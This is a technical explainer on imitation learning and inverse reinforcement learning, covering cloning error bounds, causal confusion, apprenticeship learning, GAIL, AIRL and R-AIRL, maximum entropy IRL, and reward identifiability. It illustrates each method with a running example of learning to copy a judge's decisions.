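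Their argument compares whole hearings. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is running the hearing. The learner's shortfall is at most that chance multiplied by R. Minimising the log loss selects the policy that makes the recorded hearings, taken as wholes, most probable. Foster and colleagues proved that this keeps the chance of any disagreement small, however long the hearings are. With probability 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

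8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recorded hearings and 95% confidence, this comes to 8.5% of R, and the number of steps does not appear in the formula. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T, so the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². They also proved that no method, including those that question the expert, can improve on this in general under the same assumptions.

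The result depends on four assumptions:

- One of the candidate policies is exactly the expert's.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, so longer hearings do not require a larger set of candidates.
- Training minimises the log loss.
- The expert is consistent. If she varies her choices at random, the number of hearings needed can grow with T² again when every step earns a reward.

Foster and colleagues met the first assumption in their experiments by giving the learner the same type of neural network as the expert. The learner then did no worse as tasks got longer, both in a simulated walking task and in an Atari game. Nobody can do the same when the expert is a judge. Since 2025, several researchers have studied what happens when the assumptions fail.

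Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped the assumption that some candidate matches the expert exactly. Without it, cloning's error can be about T times that of the best candidate, by their measure. Better methods exist in principle, but the researchers found strong evidence that no fast algorithm can remove most of the penalty. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step faces the same barrier, even if it queries the expert.

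Experts are also harder to copy when they are inconsistent, as Goldberg's clinicians were in applying their own rules. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analysed learners that try to match such an expert at her best. If a judge slips at random in 5% of steps, about 8% of her 50-step hearings contain no slips, compared with about 1 in 28,500 of her 200-step hearings. The researchers proved that, unless slips are very rare, any method restricted to recordings needs a number of them that grows exponentially with the length of the hearing. If the learner can question the expert, the growth is only polynomial, because the learner can follow its own path without her slips diverting it and average out the slips in her answers.

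A learner that can question the expert may also have less to learn. A judge might open hearings in two equally good ways and choose between them by some complicated habit. A clone has to learn the habit, so copying her can be harder than running a hearing well. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, proved that a learner that can question the expert only needs to be able to represent how good each action is when the expert takes over afterwards. In general, this is not enough for a learner that has only recordings. In their experiments, questioning the expert helped most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

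A clone's errors can be worse when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system the clone controls is stable. Most of a judge's procedural decisions are choices among a few options, so the results for separate actions are more relevant to her.

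### Right action, wrong cue

A system that acts on a correlation in its training data may break that correlation by acting, whereas a classifier's predictions leave it unchanged. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A system trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings very well, but on the road the light stays off until the system brakes, so the system has no cue to start braking. A system that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

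The same thing could happen in a courtroom. Suppose the clerk marks the room as free as soon as the judge signals that she will adjourn, just before the order goes on record. A clone could learn to adjourn whenever the room is marked free, and it would be almost perfect in tests on the judge's own hearings. But when running a hearing itself, it would never adjourn, because the clerk wouldn't mark the room as free until the clone signaled that it would adjourn. Without access to the room bookings, the clone might have learned the judge's real reason for adjourning, for example that one side had not yet received the evidence.

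De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification. They reproduced it in several video games and control tasks by letting the learner also see the expert's previous action. In Pong, the extra information helped the learner predict the expert's moves but made it play worse. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained two systems to drive in a realistic video game and gave only one of them a record of the car's recent positions.

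| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on the expert's driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The system with the history predicted the expert better but drove worse by every other measure. Recent positions show what the driver has just been doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for a learner that repeats the expert's previous action. A system trained on a judge who usually rules on objections in runs, sustaining several and then overruling several, could learn the same shortcut and repeat the judge's last ruling.

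To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network to work with any subset of the recorded variables. Ten variables give 1,024 subsets, each a different hypothesis about what the expert responds to. The program looks for conflict cases, where the hypotheses' predictions differ most, and asks the expert what she would do. In the example, it would ask the judge about a hearing where one side lacks the evidence but the room is not marked free. DAgger would reach such hearings too, though without looking for them. On two simple control tasks, this method earned higher rewards than DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other to do as well.

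Questions did not help in the Atari games, so the researchers had to try out the hypotheses and compare the scores, but courts have no scores to compare. De Haan and colleagues had also planted the misleading variables themselves and had yet to show that the method works in realistic settings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as an unsolved hazard, because each known form has needed its own fix or many expert queries. It also reports that some researchers dispute the diagnosis and blame the shift in situations that the learner's own actions cause. For a programmer, the two explanations overlap, because a false cue causes errors when the learner's actions break its link with the real cause.

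### What the expert saw and the record omits

In causal confusion, the data include the real reason for the expert's action, but in other cases that reason is missing. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a gust of wind affects both the expert's steering and a measurement the learner can see. The learner cannot observe the gust, so it treats the measurement as a reason to turn.

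Suppose a judge stops cross-examinations when witnesses are close to breaking down. The transcripts don't record a witness's face or voice, but they do record requests for water, which distressed witnesses often make. A model trained on these transcripts to copy the judge may therefore learn to stop the questioning whenever a witness asks for water, even if the witness is only thirsty on a hot day.

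More transcripts would not solve this. Suppose a set of moments look identical in the transcripts, and the judge stopped the questioning in 60% of them. The policy with the lowest log loss assigns a 60% probability to stopping. A system that stops at random with that probability will stop as often as she does but agree with her only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), because the transcripts don't show which witnesses are distressed. A system that always stops would agree with her 60% of the time, but it would cut off every calm witness. Foster and colleagues' first assumption fails here, since no policy based on the transcript alone can match hers.

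Asking the expert may not help either. If she sees only the transcript, she lacks the same information the system does. If she watches the witness, her answers will depend on information the system still lacks. Recording more, for example on video, addresses this directly, but it also adds false cues that the system could learn.

Earlier steps in the same hearing can sometimes substitute for the missing information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes facts that only the expert observes from disturbances that neither she nor the learner observes. A witness's earlier answers may give clues to the expert-only facts, such as the witness's distress. Disturbances that neither observes could include background noise that makes both the witness and the judge short-tempered without her noticing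 it. A clone might then wrongly treat the witness's short answers as the cause of her curtness.

Shao and colleagues use the earlier steps to predict the current situation, then estimate how the expert responds to the predictable part. A disturbance that has only just begun cannot have influenced that part, so it does not distort the estimate. The method fails if the disturbance was already present during those earlier steps. In simulated control tasks, the method outperformed earlier ways of dealing with hidden causes. However, it depends on the same kind of history that made Wang and colleagues' system drive worse, so a programmer cannot tell in advance whether adding that history will help or hinder a system in learning the expert's reasons.

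## Matching an expert's performance without finding the expert's reward

Behavioural cloning copies what an expert did in each situation. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm instead matches the overall totals of her behaviour, such as, in driving, how often she hits another car and how long she spends in each lane. If her values depend only on those totals, a learner that matches the totals does as well as she does by her own standards, even if nobody learns what those standards are.

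### The guarantee

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k features, w · φ(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The programmer chooses the features but does not know the weights.

The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

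A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are a list of k numbers. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the policy's value is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value whatever the weights are. The programmer estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the expert's demonstrations.

Now suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of hers. For any admissible weights, the difference in value between the learner and the expert is

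|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E|  
≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖  
≤ 1 · ε = ε.

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The third holds because a weight vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 has length at most 1. The bound covers the expert's true weights because they are among the admissible ones. The bound does not require the expert to act optimally.

### The algorithm

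The remaining problem is to find such a policy. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, forming a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

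Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, in which the algorithm guesses a reward that would explain why the expert behaves differently from every policy on the list. It uses the same calculation as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that needs only basic vector arithmetic for this step and converged slightly faster in their tests.

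When the loop stops, no admissible weights put the expert more than ε ahead of every policy on the list. At least one policy is therefore nearly as good as she is, or better, but the algorithm does not identify which. A programmer can inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one. Alternatively, the program can choose one at random at the start of each task, with probabilities that bring the average totals as close as possible to the expert's. The three-line argument then applies to this mixture of policies.

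Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. They also proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within ε of the expert's performance if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

Neither bound depends on the number of states, so the method can work even when the expert has visited only a tiny fraction of them. The second bound is very conservative. With 15 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, it requires about 19,200 demonstrations. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the best weighted-sum approximation.

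### Two judges with the same totals

Suppose the appeals judge decides 100 cases in which precedent and sympathy conflict, siding with precedent in 80 and with sympathy in 20. If each case is a single step, with one feature for precedent and one for sympathy, her feature expectations are (0.8, 0.2).

Suppose the loop starts with a policy that always sides with sympathy, which has feature expectations (0, 1). The weights that best separate the expert from this policy are about 0.71 on precedent and −0.71 on sympathy. The best policy for those weights always follows precedent and has feature expectations (1, 0). The expert's totals lie on the straight line between the two policies, so no weights put her ahead of both, and the loop stops. The resulting mixture of the two policies follows precedent with 80% probability and sympathy with 20% probability.

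This mixture does exactly as well as the judge under any weights on the two features. But suppose she sides with sympathy only when the defendant is under 21. Age is not one of the features, so the mixture is lenient at random and agrees with her in only 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). A colleague who departs from precedent only when the sentence exceeds ten years, also in 20 cases out of 100, has the same feature expectations, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two judges. A feature for siding with young defendants would help with the first judge, but only if the programmer thought to add it.

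The weights are even less informative than the policies, because they describe how the expert differs from the learner's earlier attempts and so depend on what those attempts were. If the loop had started from the policy that always follows precedent, its first weights for the same judge would have been −0.71 on precedent and 0.71 on sympathy, the reverse of the weights above.

### Grids and driving styles

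Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions. On average, about one region in ten carried a reward, and each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the learner in a random direction. They compared the algorithm with a simple mimic, which repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen her act and moved at random elsewhere. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the mimic needed. Two other learners, which used a single rule for each region, beat the mimic at first but never reached the expert's level because their rules were too coarse.

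The comparison was set up in the algorithm's favour. The algorithm was given the effect of every move in advance, its features fitted the rewards exactly, and it was scored on the best policy on its list. The mimic, unlike a neural network, also could not generalise from one cell to the next.

The better-known experiment used a driving simulator in which the learner's car travelled at 56 mph, faster than every other car. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. Five features recorded the car's position across the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers inspected the policies and picked one for each style. These all resembled the demonstrations, but the researchers could not score them because nobody had written down a true reward.

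| Style | Time in collision, driver | Time in collision, learner | Weight on collisions | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer lanes further right | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 |
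| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

The learner's collision rates are close to the drivers', and the collision weights have the right sign for the four drivers who cared about collisions. The weights in the last row are harder to interpret as the driver's values. That driver ignored other cars, yet the weight on collisions is slightly positive. The driver never entered the left or right lane and stated no preference between them, but the penalty for the right lane is almost twice the penalty for the left. Any penalties big enough to keep the car in the middle lane would have produced the same driving. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the weights on those lanes are almost identical.

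Abbeel and Ng thought the weights generally made intuitive sense, but warned that "our theory makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found".

### Is it just imitation?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that the algorithm directly imitates the expert, although it uses reinforcement learning as a tool. He treats the weights as a classifier. Step 2 finds a test that distinguishes the expert from the learner's attempts so far, and step 4 searches for a policy that passes it. He concludes that the learner will never outperform the expert and will reproduce every one of her quirks that a weighted sum of the features can measure.

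The mixture matches the judge's performance to within the tolerance ε, but individual policies on the list may do better or worse than she does by her own standards. The policy that always follows precedent does better if she cares only about precedent and her 20 departures from it were lapses, but worse if they were deliberate mercy towards young defendants. Her feature expectations are the same in both cases, so a programmer who wants to improve on her must already know something about her values.

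In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano describes two kinds of learner. A liberal learner tries to work out the expert's goals and pursue them. It needs a model of the expert's limitations, and may end up acting very differently from her. A conservative learner tries to do at least as well as the expert under every reward in some large class. Christiano concentrates on the conservative learner because he would not trust inferred values for evaluating behavior wildly different from the expert's.

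Imitation goes wrong when the learner cannot do what the expert does. Christiano's example is a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human. The learner then keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in some other way. Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem by assuming that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for any reward weights.

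Arbital's *Against mimicry* has a starker example. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot can also stack the blocks, but needs ten seconds. Knocking them over every time would match the person's behavior in 5% of trials, while stacking them slowly would never match it. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is therefore to fail every time. Christiano takes this as a sign that imitating an expert is often harder than achieving her goal by other means.

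In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the expert adapt. She still has to accomplish the task, but she tries to do it in a way that the classifier mistakes for the learner's. In the game, she would stop collecting stars. Similarly, if the system cannot see witnesses' faces, a judge could base her demonstrations on the transcript alone. The expert has to understand what the classifier is responding to, and the approach fails if she and the learner have no method in common. In Christiano's example, one can only walk and the other can only crawl.

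Another common objection is that imitation can never take a system beyond human ability. Christiano replied that the expert can have AI assistants. A chess player might use one assistant to evaluate moves and another to point out key considerations, and a new system would then learn to imitate the player and assistants together. The next expert could use that system as an assistant, and the process could repeat. He thought this could in principle go well past human level, but called it an open question whether it would make full use of what AI systems can do.

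### Replacing the feature list

Christiano also wanted to see the same scheme with a neural network as the classifier. Ho and Ermon (2016) built such a system, GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They first analysed what happens when a programmer infers a reward from an expert and then trains a policy on it. This amounts to looking for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it reaches each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less.

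Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is a special case that compares only k weighted sums of these frequencies. If the reward can be any function, the learner has to match the frequencies exactly. Only one policy has any given occupancy measure, so the learner ends up with the expert's own policy. Allowing more reward functions therefore makes the learner copy the expert more closely. The learner would no longer confuse the two judges, provided the description of each case includes the defendant's age and the sentence.

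An exact match is impractical, because the learner would have to avoid every action missing from a limited set of recordings. GAIL looks for an approximate match by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Train a classifier to tell the learner's steps from the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy so that its steps look more like the expert's to the classifier.

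Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where random actions score zero. It equalled the expert on the most difficult task, making a humanoid figure walk, with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Matching feature expectations did worse than random actions on a task with a four-legged figure, which shows how much that method depends on the choice of features. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching movement.

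GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from a known reward. As with DAgger, a system learning to run hearings would have to practice on simulated ones.

### Getting a reward back out

GAIL produces a policy but no usable reward. Once the learner's steps are indistinguishable from the expert's, the best the classifier can do is give every step a probability of 0.5, which doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

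Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the classifier to avoid this. In their method, AIRL, the probability that a step is the expert's is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)).

The program is given π(a | s), the probability that the learner's policy gives to the action, and has to learn only f. When the learner matches the expert, D is still 0.5, but exp(f) must now equal π(a | s). So f is higher for actions the expert is more likely to take.

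Used alone, this f mostly encourages mimicry of the expert, because it depends on how the training environment works as well as on what she wants. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to capture the reward for being in a state and h the rewards expected from then on. They proved that g equals the expert's true reward, up to a constant, if that reward depends only on the state and every action has a fixed result. The proof also assumes that the expert is optimal in a specific sense, which allows for some randomness, and that the connections between states meet a technical condition. If a judge cares about how she reaches a ruling, her reward doesn't depend only on the state unless the state records how she got there.

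In experiments, AIRL imitated experts about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same, and did far better when the environment changed after training. The experts were programs the researchers had trained on a known reward, so they were close to optimal by design.

### A reward for reasoning

Abbeel and Ng's method evaluates an expert's behaviour as a whole, so it is hard to apply to a single step. A classifier that can recognise a winning game of chess may well be unable to recognise a good move. Christiano suggested that experts could explain each step and that systems could learn from both the steps and the explanations. Recent work with language models similarly uses worked solutions that record the reasoning behind an answer.

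Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted AIRL to such solutions and called the result R-AIRL. Cai and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, set up a similar contest between a critic and a language model that mimics expert answers.

In R-AIRL, a classifier estimates the probability, D, that each token (a word or part of a word) in a solution belongs to good reasoning. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the language model's own that reach the same answer as the expert. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions with errors added, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The reward for a token is log D − log(1 − D), and the model trains on its own solutions to increase this reward. R-AIRL uses an ordinary classifier without AIRL's special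 formula, so Fu and colleagues' proof does not show that R-AIRL recovers the expert's true reward.

The researchers tried scoring every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last. Scoring only the last token usually worked best, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers with that method. It also shows the results of fine-tuning on the expert solutions (behavioural cloning applied to text) and of training with a reward for correct answers.

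| Questions | Model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Medicine (MedReason) | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
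| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine comparisons, but outside arithmetic its gains were less than two points, which is within the margin of error. The comparisons also leave out the models' scores before training, so part of the gap in arithmetic could exist because fine-tuning made the models worse. Only the arithmetic solutions came from people; language models wrote the rest, though doctors checked the quality of the medical ones.

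The learned reward was also useful after training. Using it to choose one of a model's 16 solutions gave higher accuracy than choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from a model that R-AIRL had trained badly and that got only 38.4% of answers correct. To test whether the reward could locate mistakes, the researchers inserted a single error into correct arithmetic solutions and looked for the sharpest fall in the reward. In the best case, this fall was within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. For the same model, it was within one token 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

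These results depend heavily on how the researchers labelled the examples. In a test on a smaller model, Fanconi and colleagues left out the comparison with the expert's answers, so the classifier mainly had to tell expert text from the model's text. Accuracy was 31% without the comparison and 56% with it, and the correlation between the reward and correctness was 0.18 instead of 0.47. Without the comparison, a classifier can succeed by recognising the expert's style, and one trained on a judge's opinions could succeed by learning her stock phrases.

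Comparing answers would help less with a judge, because it would only check her verdicts. If the record had no cases where sympathy and precedent conflict, R-AIRL would count a model's reasoning as good even if the model followed sympathy and the judge followed precedent. The spoiled solutions add some information that verdicts lack, but they are easiest to make in arithmetic, where changing a sign reliably breaks a calculation. To spoil a judge's opinion, a programmer would need to know which sentences the ruling actually depended on.

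## What choices reveal when the expert is rational

The learners described so far missed the expert's reasons partly because their records were short or left out something she saw. Suppose instead that a learner has unlimited records of everything the expert saw and did, knows what every action leads to, and knows the exact rule by which she turns her values into choices. The expert's choices will usually still fit many reward functions, and some of these give wrong predictions of what she would do in other settings.

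### An expert who always chooses best

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

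R lists the reward of each state. P_a is the table of transition probabilities when the expert takes action a in every state, P_π is the same table for her policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if she follows her policy. So the condition means that, in every state, the action she chooses leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

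Any constant reward, including zero, meets this condition for any policy. If R meets it, so do R doubled and R with 5 added in every state. Suppose a judge can end each hearing with a careful ruling or a quick one, and always chooses the careful one. Rewards of 1 for a careful ruling and 0 for a quick one fit her behaviour, but so do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. They also added a penalty that, as The Gradient explains, pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states. These rules produce a single reward, but it may not be the expert's.

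Some of the ambiguity is harmless, and Amin and Singh call this kind representational unidentifiability. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so no environment could distinguish them. Experimental unidentifiability is more serious, because two rewards that fit the expert's behaviour in one environment would lead to different behaviour in another. The zero reward fits any behaviour in any number of environments, so a learner has to assume that the expert prefers some states to others.

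### Maximum entropy

Real experts are rarely so consistent. The judge, for example, sided with precedent in 80 of 100 conflict cases and with sympathy in 20. All 100 verdicts are optimal only if she weighs precedent and sympathy equally, which would mean she had no preference between them. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can match her totals with a mixture of policies, but in longer tasks many different mixtures may have the same totals.

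Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among them. They consider every probability distribution over paths (whole sequences of states and actions) that matches the expert's average feature totals. From these they pick the one with the highest entropy, which means the most evenly spread. It favours no path more than the totals require. When actions have fixed results, this distribution has the form

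P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z,

where f(path) lists the feature totals along the path, w holds the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The learner finds the weights as follows:

1. Start with any weights.
2. Compute the feature totals that the formula predicts.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the expert collects more of than predicted, and lower the others.
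4. Repeat until the predicted totals match hers.

With equal weights, the formula predicts that the judge will follow precedent in 50 of 100 conflict cases. She did so in 80, so the weight on precedent rises until it exceeds the weight on sympathy by log 4, or about 1.39. Unlike the signs of Abbeel and Ng's weights, this difference doesn't depend on the starting point. But the formula treats her 20 exceptions as noise, so it still can't distinguish her from a colleague who has the same totals but makes exceptions for other reasons.

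Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each route, including the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from each trip's start and destination.

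| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the route correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Weights that make the drivers' routes win by the widest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The learned weights improved on the fastest route by about six points, which is evidence that they predict driving in Pittsburgh. But nobody could check whether they matched what the drivers cared about.

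The third row of the table applies the exponential formula to each action instead of each path:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and choosing the best actions afterwards. β measures how consistently the expert chooses high-value actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high β she almost always takes the best action. Many researchers use the inverse of β, called the temperature.

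The two formulas can give different probabilities for the same choice. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination. One starts with a left turn at the first junction. The other two start with a right turn and split at a second junction. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of 1/3, so drivers turn right two-thirds of the time. Under the action formula, the two turns at the first junction are equally good, so drivers turn right half the time.

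If a judge adjourns in two-thirds of cases, and adjourning leaves her two equally good ways to continue, the first formula implies that she is indifferent between adjourning and ruling, while the second implies that she prefers to adjourn. A later formula, maximum causal entropy, treats future options as the first does but also handles actions with uncertain results. Most of the theory below uses it.

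### What a single verdict rate can show

If a case ends with the verdict, both formulas reduce to the same one:

P(affirm) = 1 / (1 + e^−βΔ),

where Δ is how much more the judge values affirming than reversing. Only the product βΔ affects the probability. A judge who affirms 73% of appeals of a certain kind may have a consistency of 1 and a difference in value of 1. She may equally have a consistency of 2 and a difference of 0.5, which would make her steadier but less concerned about the result. More verdicts would measure the 73% more precisely without separating the two numbers.

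Researchers usually set β to 1. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as measuring rewards in units of the temperature. One judge's preferences can still be compared with each other as long as her consistency stays the same. If she affirms 73% of one kind of appeal and 88% of another, βΔ is 1 for the first kind and 2 for the second, so her preference for affirming is twice as strong for the second kind. But if those rates come from two different judges, the second judge may have a stronger preference for affirming or may just be more consistent.

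A judge's inconsistency helps a learner infer how strongly she prefers one verdict to the other. A perfectly consistent judge would affirm every appeal of both kinds, so her record would show which verdict she preferred but not how strongly. But the inferred strength depends on how the learner assumes the noise is distributed. Under the exponential rule, a judge who affirms 99.9% of one kind of appeal and 73% of the other has a preference about seven times as strong in the first. If her noise followed a normal distribution instead, the ratio would be about five.

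The noise also has two possible explanations. Economists had been using an equivalent model since the 1980s, most influentially in the work of John Rust. In Rust's model the decision-maker chooses without any randomness, but each option carries an extra gain or loss that she sees and the researcher doesn't. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these hidden gains and losses follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, Rust's model and maximum entropy IRL predict exactly the same behaviour. In one of Kang's examples, a researcher wants to infer from physicians' treatment decisions how they trade risk against benefit. The same records could come from physicians who choose somewhat at random or from physicians who respond precisely to symptoms that were never recorded.

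### Moving reward from one step to another

Sequences of decisions add another ambiguity. An action's value combines its immediate reward with the rewards expected later, and choices depend only on the total. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much this leaves open for a noisily rational expert whose consistency is known. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces the expert's policy and makes v(s) the value of each state:

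R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. No other rewards fit the policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 400 values. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The reward function therefore still has 100 degrees of freedom, however long the record of choices is.

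The rewards that fit differ from one another by potential shaping. This means giving each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Along any path, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

All the potential terms cancel except the starting state's potential, which the expert's choices cannot affect. So the theorem is that, when the reward is a function of state and action, a noisily rational expert's behaviour in one environment identifies her reward only up to potential shaping.

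Suppose a judge can decide a case at once or first order a medical report. Ordering subtracts 0.3 for fees and delay, and a useful report arrives with probability 0.8. Deciding is worth 1 with a useful report and 0 without one. The discount factor is 1, which works because every case ends within two steps. Ordering is therefore worth −0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.5.

We can move the one unit of reward from deciding with the report to the report's arrival. When she orders, she can expect 0.8 of a unit, so the reward for ordering becomes −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5. Deciding with the report is then worth 0.

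| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for ordering | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reward for deciding with a useful report | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for deciding without one | 0 | 0 |
| Total value of ordering if 80% of reports are useful | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total value of ordering if 10% are useful | −0.2 | 0.5 |

In the first court, a judge with a consistency of 1 would order a report in 62% of cases under either reward. Suppose she moves to a court where useful reports arrive with probability 0.1. The original reward describes a judge who wants to make informed decisions, so under it deciding at once is now better, and she orders in only 45% of cases. Under the shaped reward she still orders in 62%, because that reward describes a judge who likes ordering reports.

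The shaped reward fails in the second court because it includes the first court's 0.8. If the learner had assigned the unit of reward to the report's arrival, its expected value would have fallen to 0.1 in the second court, and ordering would again have been worth −0.2. But the learner cannot tell from the first court's records whether the reward is for ordering the report or for receiving it.

### When the ambiguity matters

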